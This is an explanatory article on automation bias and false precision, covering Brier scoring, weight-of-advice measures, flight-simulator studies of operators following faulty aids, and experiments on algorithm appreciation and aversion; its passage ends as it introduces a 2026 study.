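# Automation bias and false precision when people rely on machine probability estimates

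## How deference to a machine's probability is defined and measured

A probability estimate is a stated chance, such as 70%, that a defined event will happen or that a condition is present. People now get many such estimates from machines. Courts and hospitals use risk scores, news sites publish election models, and language models can give a percentage for almost any event in the news. One long-standing worry about these estimates is automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of finding and checking information oneself. Another is false precision, which means stating or reading a number as more exact than the evidence or method behind it can support.

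Suppose a manager at a shipping firm thinks it 40% likely that dockers will strike this month, and a forecasting model then shows her 73%. She could go wrong in at least three ways. She could move too far towards 73%. She could treat the difference between 73% and 70% as meaningful, and charter a spare ship because her firm's rule is to charter above 72%. Or she could fail to ask what the number is based on, for instance whether the model's data stop before last week's union vote. She can make one of these mistakes without making the others. If she ends at 45%, for example, she has hardly given the model too much weight, but she may not have looked at any evidence.

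### Scoring a probability

How far she should move depends on how good the model's probabilities are, and the outcome of one strike can't show that. If the dockers stay at work, the model may still have been right, since events with a 73% chance fail to happen 27% of the time. Judging the model requires many resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are known. A model is well calibrated if its stated chances match the outcomes on such questions, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen.

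The most common score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those generally used today.

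Say the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − f)². Otherwise the penalty is f². The expected score is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so even a perfect forecaster scores above zero unless the event is certain or impossible. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.73 gives 0.2109, and stating 0.4 gives 0.30. Brier's example has ten daily forecasts, with rain on three of the days. A forecaster who can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy does best by saying 0.3 every time, and still scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, or 0.21 on the scale used today.

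Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that a score based on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome would reward forecasters for saying 0 or 1. If the true chance is 0.7, the expected unsquared gap is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

For forecasts that take a limited set of values, Kolassa splits the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities miss the observed frequencies, so lower is better and a calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups whose frequencies differ from the overall average, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, and is highest when they happen half the time. In Kolassa's example, 64 forecasts use five values from 0 to 1, and 30 of the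 events happen. Of the 12 events forecast at 75%, 9 happen, which matches the forecast exactly, but 2 of the 8 events forecast at 0% also happen. Reliability is 0.012, resolution is 0.061 and uncertainty is 0.249, for a Brier score of 0.199.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A weather forecaster who gives a 0.3 probability of rain on each of ten days is perfectly calibrated if it rains on three of them, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier scores from different sets of questions also cannot be used to rank two forecasters, because one set may have been harder.

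By the same arithmetic, stating 73% when the true chance is 70% worsens the expected score by only 0.0009, which hardly matters unless a threshold such as the charter rule falls between the two figures. Track records are also rarely long enough to distinguish them. Across n events with a true chance of 0.7, the share that happens has a standard error of √(0.21/n), so a three-point gap amounts to two standard errors only when n reaches about 900 resolved questions, all with the same stated percentage.

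Reporting 73% is not necessarily a mistake. It may be the model's best estimate, and rounding would discard any information in the last digit. An exact figure can also be justified by the method that produced it, without a long track record. For example, a fair die has a 16.7% chance of landing on six because its six faces are equally likely. False precision occurs when someone treats the last digit as known although neither the track record nor the method supports it.

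### How far to move

Psychologists study advice with a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which a person (the judge) gives a first estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If the manager goes from 40% to 60%, she has covered 20 of the 33 points between her first estimate and the model's, so her weight of advice is 0.61. It would be 0.30 if she stopped at 50%, 0 if she stayed at 40% and 1 if she copied the model. Researchers studying AI advice also count how often people agree with the machine or switch to its answer, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that only the weight of advice, among these common measures, extends to numerical estimates.

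The ratio can be misleadingly large or undefined when the model's estimate is close or equal to the person's first estimate. If the model had given 42%, a small shift from 40% to 45% would produce a weight of 2.5, and if it had given 40%, there would be no weight at all. Researchers therefore trim the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out cases with a gap under five units and truncates the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. Truncation gives a person who moves away from the machine's number the same weight as one who ignores it.

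The measured deference also depends on how the weights are averaged. Suppose someone moves 10 points towards advice that is 10 points away on one question and 50 points away on another. The two weights are 1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6. A least-squares fit to both cases gives 0.23 because wide gaps have more influence on it. Both are legitimate summaries of the same behaviour, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which one each study used.

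What the weight ought to be is a separate matter. Let the human's estimate miss the true chance by an error with variance H, and the machine's by an error with variance M. Suppose that both are unbiased, so that the errors average out to zero, and that the errors are independent of each other. Giving the machine weight w produces a final estimate with error variance

(1 − w)²H + w²M.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wM = (1 − w)H, and so

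w* = H / (H + M).

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same result in a different way, using the example of a judge with error variance 3 and an adviser with error variance 1. The advice should get 75% of the weight, which for the manager means ending at about 65%. The combined estimate then has an error variance of 0.75. Copying the model would give the advice too much weight and moving only halfway would give it too little, and either would result in an error variance of 1.

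Minimising squared error around the true chance also minimises the expected Brier score, because the forecast affects only the (f − p)² part of that score. Published Brier scores are still not enough to calculate w*, because they give only the difference between the variances H and M, and w* depends on their ratio. Suppose the human averages 0.20 and the machine 0.18 on the same questions. If the unavoidable part, p(1 − p), averages 0.17, then H is 0.03, M is 0.01 and w* is 0.75. If it averages 0.10, then H is 0.10, M is 0.08 and w* is 0.56.

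Independence is the most doubtful of the assumptions, since the manager and the model may well have drawn on the same news reports. Errors they share do not cancel when she combines the two numbers, so combining helps her less. The best weight also shifts towards the more accurate source, or stays at one half if the two are equally accurate. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation between the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. With variances of 3 and 1, that happens at a correlation of about 0.58. If the machine is the more accurate source, the best estimate then lies beyond the machine's number, on the side away from the manager's.

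The best answer can also lie beyond both numbers when each forecaster holds a separate piece of evidence, a case the formula leaves out because it treats the two estimates as noisy readings of one quantity. If strikes happen in half of such disputes, and independent evidence moves the manager to 70% and the model to 73%, multiplying the odds gives about 86%. If the manager gave that answer, her weight of advice would be above 5, but a study that truncates at 1 would score her as if she had copied the machine's estimate.

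The benchmark w* holds under stated conditions and is hard to apply in practice. Combinations with estimated weights often do worse than a plain average, which Claeskens and colleagues attribute to the error added by estimating the weights. Bednarik and Schultze similarly find that a judge who misjudges the ratio of abilities can do worse than one who simply averages. A person who averages their own estimate with that of a machine of unknown quality is therefore not obviously making a mistake.

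### What counts as too much

"People overweight machines" can mean that they give a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person, or that they give it more than w*, the weight they should give it. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called the preference for a machine's advice over a person's algorithm appreciation. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is avoiding an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. If w* is 0.75 and people give a model a weight of 0.45 but a human adviser with identical advice 0.30, they show algorithm appreciation and still give the model too little weight. This is plausible because people usually move less than halfway towards advice of any kind. Conversely, if w* is 0.3, people who give a human 0.7 and a machine 0.6 give the machine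 less weight than the human but still twice as much as they should.

Much research on AI advice counts accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 13 measured over-reliance in roughly this way. They concluded that the field has not yet agreed on its measures. Defining reliance by whether the advice was correct hardly works for probabilities, because an estimate of a 73% chance of a strike is neither correct nor incorrect, whether or not the strike happens.

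Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that defining over-reliance as accepting wrong advice causes problems even when the advice is yes or no. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that they follow the AI too little. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which the definition calls over-reliance.

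The usual count of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected can make over-reliance look like the bigger problem even when a person's only fault is following the machine too rarely. In a hypothetical example, a person and a machine disagree on 100 cases, the machine is right in 80 of them, and nothing in the cases indicates which 80. The best policy is to follow the machine every time. Someone who follows it in 90 cases picked at random will, on average, accept 18 wrong answers and reject 8 right ones.

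Guo and colleagues therefore compare how often a person sides with the machine when the two disagree with how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would. They separately measure the loss from failing to distinguish cases where the machine is better from those where the human is. The same comparison applies to probabilities, with w*, the weight that minimises expected error, as the standard. Over-reliance is giving the machine's estimate more weight than w*, and under-reliance is giving it less.

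### Not looking

A weight measures how far the manager moved her estimate, but not what she read before moving it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The manager makes this error if the model puts a strike at a second port at 3% and she therefore never opens the local news that reports a walkout there. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output although other available information contradicts it. She makes this error if she charters a ship because of the model's 73% estimate on the morning the union announces a settlement.

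Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two lapses. The manager may not have read about the settlement, or she may have read about it and believed the model anyway. A reminder to check the news would help only in the first case.

The derivation of w* assumes that the manager forms her own estimate from her own evidence. If she stops gathering evidence because she has the model, her error variance H rises, and so does w*. Giving the model more weight is then correct, given how little she knows. But the error of the combined estimate also rises, in the example from 0.75 towards the model's own error of 1, and comparing her weight with w* would not reveal any over-reliance.

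## Flight simulator experiments in which operators stopped checking

The term automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines and regulators were handing more cockpit work to computers, largely because investigators had traced many accidents to human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers would remove some errors and create others. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues attributed the new errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut.

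People who watch gauges miss things even without a computer. To show that the computer caused misses, the researchers needed to compare people who had one with people who didn't.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published that comparison in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka describes the procedure in the NASA report. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. In one part of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took constant attention. In another, a marker crossed a map, and they had to press a button whenever it passed a waypoint. A third part showed four gauges, and when one went into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button.

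Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in the fourth part of the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who noticed a conflict therefore knew to believe the gauges and the map over the aid.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message on 6, and on the other 6 issued a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted.

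| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and 23% followed all of them. On the six unannounced events, Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as noticing. This partly explains why the unaided students missed only 3% of those events, although they responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. The comparison between the groups still holds, because both faced the same six events and were scored by the same rule.

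The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. These totals count the unaided students as correct on all six wrong-directive events, since they had no directive to follow. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on more than about 20 events in 100, instead of 12, for its users to do worse than people without it. This estimate assumes that users wouldn't check a less reliable aid more often. It also treats all errors as equal, although shutting down a healthy engine is far more serious than missing a waypoint.

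The students underrated the aid. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%. They still failed to check it, so a person's stated opinion of a machine may be a poor guide to how closely they watch it.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

Students have little training and nothing at stake, but Mosier and colleagues also ran a companion study with professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The crew-alerting system then displayed a false fire message, and virtually all of the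 pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

Some of the pilots also remembered confirming signals that the simulator had never shown. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, call this "phantom memory" and note that it recurred in a 2001 study. They interpret it as a tendency to see what one expects to see. The pilots may instead have filled in the missing signals later, when they had to explain a decision that broke their own rule. In either case, people's own reports are weak evidence of whether they checked.

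The pilot study had no unaided group, so it can't show how many pilots would have shut down the engine without the computer's message. Aviation Today reports another experiment that did have a comparison group, in which 75% of crews with an auto-sensing checklist shut down an engine, against 25% of crews with a paper one.

Mosier and colleagues reported in 2012 that pilots with more experience showed more automation bias. They also cited a 1994 study by Riley in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automation after it had failed. They attributed this to experts' reliance on recognising patterns. An experienced pilot can look out of the window and see that it is time to descend, but a column of digits with a misplaced decimal point looks much like a correct one, so an expert has to read it as slowly as a novice would to find the error.

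### Why they did not check

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people who follow a wrong directive fail to look at the gauges or look and believe the computer anyway. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, and for each one the experimenters told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to 1 (always following the computer), the students averaged 0.01. They generally went with whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 other students averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, since these students showed no general tendency to discount them.

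That is reasonable but not conclusive. The aircraft average conceals two clusters, at about −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. The students also had both reliabilities printed on the page and didn't have to steer with a joystick at the same time. People may also look without understanding, which the scenarios could not detect. Mosier and colleagues cite work by Sarter and others on pilots who failed to notice that the automation was in an inappropriate mode. These pilots had often looked straight at the display but didn't know the system well enough to see that anything was wrong.

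Skitka's group proposed that people stopped checking gauges they knew to be accurate because the aid gave them an answer with less effort. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. An aid might have the same effect as a teammate. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility did follow more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more events (0.44). But they reported this feeling in a questionnaire after the session, and may simply have been describing what they had just done.

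Other results fit the effort explanation less well. The students with the aid reported trying just as hard as those without it and found the task just as difficult. They were also no better at tracking the target, where any saved effort might have shown. This evidence is weak, though, because the effort questions asked whether students had tried to respond faster and track better, and a student could do both while ignoring the gauges.

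The group's second proposal was that people treat the computer as an authority because they assume it is smarter than they are. This seems the least well supported of the explanations. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were infallible and the aid was not, so students who deferred to the better authority should have followed the gauges. Aviation Today suggests self-doubt instead. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may find it easier to believe that he has missed something than that the computer is wrong.

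A third explanation is that the aid diverts attention. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system so little that its failures go unnoticed. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. The student experiment fits this description, since the joystick demanded constant correction. But the unaided students had the same joystick and missed almost nothing on the six critical events, so a heavy workload can't be the whole cause. Presumably the aid made the gauges seem the safest thing to neglect. If so, the aided students should have tracked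 the target better, but they did not.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Practice alone, they concluded, does not overcome complacency. The results of Skitka's second experiment were mostly consistent with this. In it, 144 students flew alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Students told that they could verify directives followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference too small to rule out chance. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group but still 43% of the wrong directives. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each directive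 nor adding a second crew member made a difference. In the pilot study, making people accountable for their performance had no significant effect either.

Nothing in the second experiment reduced omission errors, perhaps because a directive from the aid at least reminds a trained person to check it, whereas an event that the aid misses comes with no reminder. The attention account would explain why adding a second crew member didn't help, since the co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems that the experimenters had given them.

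### Why a good record weakens checking

If an aid's messages are right 99 times in 100 and checking always reveals an error, a pilot who checks every message will, on average, confirm 99 for each error she finds. She has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no errors in 100 checks. She would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 3,000 messages if she checked only one in ten.

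Checking less often can be sensible. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, checking is worthwhile only when an undetected error would be more than 100 times as bad as having to check. If it is right 90 times in 100, more than 10 times as bad is enough. A fire warning is well worth checking in either case, because looking at five indicators takes moments and an engine is at stake. But a pilot who has reasonably stopped checking trivial messages may stop checking serious ones too.

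A more accurate aid can leave more errors undetected if people check it less. Over 1,000 messages, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors, and a person who checks 95% of the messages at random will miss about 5 of them. An aid that is right 99% of the time makes only 10 errors, but a person who checks 10% of the messages at random will miss about 9. Unless those 9 have consequences that she notices, she will assume the messages were correct. She will have seen one error in 1,000 messages and may conclude that the aid is right 99.9% of the time. She could avoid this mistake by counting only the messages she checked, but 100 checks with one error are too few for a precise estimate.

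This arithmetic may help explain why the more experienced pilots showed more bias, since they had probably seen more correct messages. It explains the students' behavior much less well, because they believed the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, often enough to make checking a gauge clearly worthwhile, and they still followed most of its wrong directives.

### From alerts to forecasts

A student in the simulator could find out whether a directive was correct by looking at a gauge on the same screen. The shipping manager who sees a 73% chance of a dock strike can check whether the model's data include last week's union vote, but can't look up the true chance.

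The error rates of 41% and 65% do not apply to forecasts, because they are shares of events for which the right answer was known and displayed. People using forecasts might still neglect other information, though. The manager may skip the local news because she has the model's number, much as the students neglected the gauges because they had the aid. Checking would take her far longer than a glance at a gauge, and after an hour of reading she might still be unsure whether 73% or 60% was the better figure. Both are reasons to expect people to check forecasts even less than alerts, but the flight experiments did not test this, because the gauges were always quick to read and always right.

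## The same advice labelled as human or algorithmic

The students in the flight simulator had either a computer aid or no aid, so the results cannot show whether they would have followed a human colleague's wrong directives just as readily. Psychologists test whether people defer to machines in particular by showing everyone in the judge-advisor set-up the same number and varying only its stated source. If people move their estimates further towards the number when they are told it came from an algorithm, the label is the likely reason.

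Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice is 0.39. It is 0.48 when the description makes the adviser sound good, about 0.37 when the description is neutral, and 0.32 when it makes the adviser sound poor. If an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised and their errors are independent, the advice should get a weight of 0.5, so people tend to give too little weight even to equally accurate advisers.

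### Photographs, pop songs and blind dates

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore ran the label test on several kinds of question. In their first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Some read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged 415 guesses.

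Two further experiments used questions that depended more on taste. In one, people forecast the ranks of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100 from a graph of each song's past ranks. In the other, people read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a stranger in a photograph, and how much that person would enjoy a dinner date with the stranger. The advice was again the average answer of earlier participants, 275 for the songs and 48 for the dates.

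| Task | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song-chart forecasts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Each time, the algorithm label increased the weight participants gave to the advice, but that weight stayed below one half. This hurt accuracy in the weight-guessing task, because the man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was only one pound off. Someone who first guessed 184 pounds and moved by the average amount would have ended at about 175 under the algorithm label and 178 under the human one. Participants couldn't know how good the advice was, and nobody checked the song and attraction advice against such an exact standard.

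People also became more confident. After each guess, they estimated the probability that it was within ten pounds of the truth. That estimate rose from 71% to 80% among those who thought an algorithm had advised them, and from 71% to 75% among the rest. Part of the larger rise was justified, since these people had moved closer to a nearly correct number. But they didn't know that, and had little reason to assume it just because the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

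More numerate participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight (a correlation of 0.21), while participants' numeracy had no clear relation to the weight they gave human advice. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did.

Logg and colleagues showed the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, many of them from a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, and asked them to predict the weights, with a better chance at a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than the human advice, but participants had given it 0.11 more, and senior researchers were as wrong as graduate students.

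The labels differed in more than one word. In the song experiment, people with the human label were told that the number came from 275 participants, while those with the algorithm label were told only that an algorithm had estimated it. Anyone who knows how well large averages perform should have preferred the human advice, so this difference makes the result more striking. In a later version of the weight-guessing task, the human adviser was a single other participant. People gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.50 and the person's advice 0.35, and when another group could choose an adviser, 39 of 52 chose the algorithm. It is reasonable to prefer almost any sensible calculation to one stranger's guess, so this version is weaker evidence of a bias towards machines.

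### The algorithm against one's own judgement

People may ignore a machine because they distrust it or because they trust themselves. To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to forecast where a US state ranked in airline passenger numbers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Before estimating, participants chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose a statistical model's answer, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

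Confidence in the model was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. Confidence in the human differed, averaging 2.53 for another participant and 2.86 for oneself. The participants had no evidence that they were better than a random stranger at ranking states by air traffic. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

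Two-thirds of people chose to bet on a model over themselves, yet the average person moves less than halfway towards an algorithm's number. One likely reason for the difference is that the bettors had not yet made an estimate of their own to give up. The instructions had also described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", whereas people in the weight-guessing task were told almost nothing about the algorithm.

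### Security professionals and three forecasts

The last numbered experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* is the closest to the subject of machine probabilities, because three of its four tasks involved estimating a probability. In these, 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals estimated the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The fourth task was the photograph again. The advice on the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament, and participants read either that it was the forecasters' average or that it came from an algorithm.

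Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when it was labelled as algorithmic, whereas the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the public's were more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues concluded that the professionals were less accurate because they had discounted the advice.

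That conclusion rests on only three events. The advice was 20% for Tesla, 12% for sanctions and 54% for Britain. Tesla fell short by 3,770 cars, but the other two events happened. The sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the advice scored 0.04, 0.77 and 0.21, an average of 0.34. A person who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice would have averaged 0.09.

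The advice may still have helped people whose first estimates were far off, which would explain the public's better scores. But every participant forecast the same three events, and having many participants doesn't make up for having so few outcomes. The professionals may have had good reason to rely less on advice about cyber attacks, if they knew more than the tournament forecasters. That reason doesn't apply to guessing a stranger's weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals relied less on the advice, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so.

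### What happens after the algorithm errs

Four years earlier, the experiments in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) had seemed to show the opposite. Participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how business students had ranked in their class on a mix of grades, career success and other criteria. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The first study had 361 participants in four groups. One group saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 students, one made its own predictions and saw the results, one did both, and one did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

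People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though its predictions were better. Among those who saw both sets of results, the model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentile points and the humans' by 27. The same pattern appeared in three more studies that varied what people saw. Two of these used the airline task, in which the model's average error was about half the humans'. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the humans, but as a group they were still among the least likely to choose it.

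In the first study, people who had seen both the model and themselves perform were less confident in the model than people who had seen neither, rating their confidence at 2.63 out of 5 against 3.04. Their confidence in their own predictions was about the same, at 2.66 against 2.70, even though they had seen themselves make larger errors than the model.

Losing some confidence in the model was sensible. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. Those who had seen both sets of results still expected too many, about 16. They expected to get only about 9 right themselves, and people actually got 2. Many therefore bet on themselves while believing that the model was more likely to be exactly right, which suggests that aversion doesn't come only from a hope that human judgement will be perfect.

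Participants in the first study would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own predictions, so avoiding the model meant giving up about 40 cents. In a weighted average of the two predictions, the best weight on the model was about 0.57 for the students and 0.80 for the states, if the errors are independent and their variances are proportional to the squares of the average errors. The best weight for the students was probably higher, because their success depended partly on luck that nobody could predict, and shared errors push the best weight towards the more accurate source.

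Logg and colleagues consider these results compatible with their own, and they are. Their participants got no feedback on the algorithm before using it, like the people in the earlier studies who had seen no results and who mostly preferred the model or were indifferent. The studies also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues forced an all-or-nothing choice, in which a small loss of confidence can have a large effect. For example, someone who lowers the weight she gives the model from 0.52 to 0.48 switches her whole bet.

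People also bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant's predictions instead of their own. But seeing the model's results still made them less likely to bet on it, so reluctance to bet against themselves doesn't explain the aversion.

In a smaller experiment that combined the label test with feedback, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023, *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*) had people decide how high to stack sandbags against a river over ten rounds. All participants saw the same forecasts, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The other nine were good. Among the 87 people analysed, the average weight given to the advice was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. The researchers found no loss of trust specific to the algorithm after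 the bad forecast, and the gap in its favour grew over the later rounds.

The study shows that one conspicuous failure doesn't always turn people against a machine permanently. It doesn't refute the earlier finding, because 87 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants also saw the average error of the adviser's last 34 forecasts, which may have made the bad one look like an exception.

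All of these tasks had answers that showed how far off each estimate was, which a single outcome can't do for a probability. If the dockers stay at work, the shipping manager might count the model's 73% as an error anyway and give up on a good model. Or she might see no clear errors and keep trusting a bad one. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Hard questions and personal ones

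In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether the label matters more when the task is harder. In three experiments with 1,500 participants, people counted the crowd in a photograph and received advice labelled as coming from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct answer.

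In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.11 on easy photographs. On hard photographs, the weight rose by 0.13 for the crowd's advice and by 0.17 for the algorithm's. The extra 0.04 was a small but reliable effect, almost identical in all three experiments. Most of the increase on hard questions occurred whether the advice was labelled as the crowd's or the algorithm's. People rely more on any adviser when they are unsure, as they should, because the best weight for advice rises with the error in one's own estimate.

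In the second experiment, the same people saw both labels, and the algorithm's advantage on easy photographs shrank to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Presumably, people compared the two sources directly and saw less reason to favour one when they could nearly count the crowd themselves.

The first experiment also found that people with the algorithm label spent slightly less time on the photographs and grew more confident in their initial guesses, which they made before seeing any advice. The two groups hadn't differed on the opening photograph. This result resembles the neglected gauges in the flight simulator, but the difference in time is barely statistically significant, and the initial guesses were no less accurate. If people do put less effort into their own estimates when they expect a machine's, the weight of advice doesn't measure that.

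*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when AI seemed more capable and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Counting a crowd doesn't call for personal treatment, because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales, for which people tend to prefer AI. Forecasts of strikes or elections seem to belong in the same category, as long as people think AI is good at them.

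The framework fits the results after errors, since a visible mistake makes a machine look less capable. It fits the blind-date experiment less well, because attraction seems very personal and people still preferred the algorithm. It also sorts studies by how capable a group of coders thought AI was at each task, and participants may have seen the tasks differently.

The appreciation appeared more in attitudes than in behaviour. Someone may say that an algorithm is the better forecaster and then barely move towards its number, so surveys of trust probably exaggerate how much people defer. In *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined how resistance to AI varies across settings and over time. They found a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, but the predicted range for a new result ran from an aversion of 1.20 to an appreciation of 0.78, so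 the average is a poor guide to the next experiment.

### One weight for every question

Most of these experiments predate the AI assistants that people now carry on their phones. For *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, published in 2026, Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people play city managers as part of a university course. Players forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme, using advice presented as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

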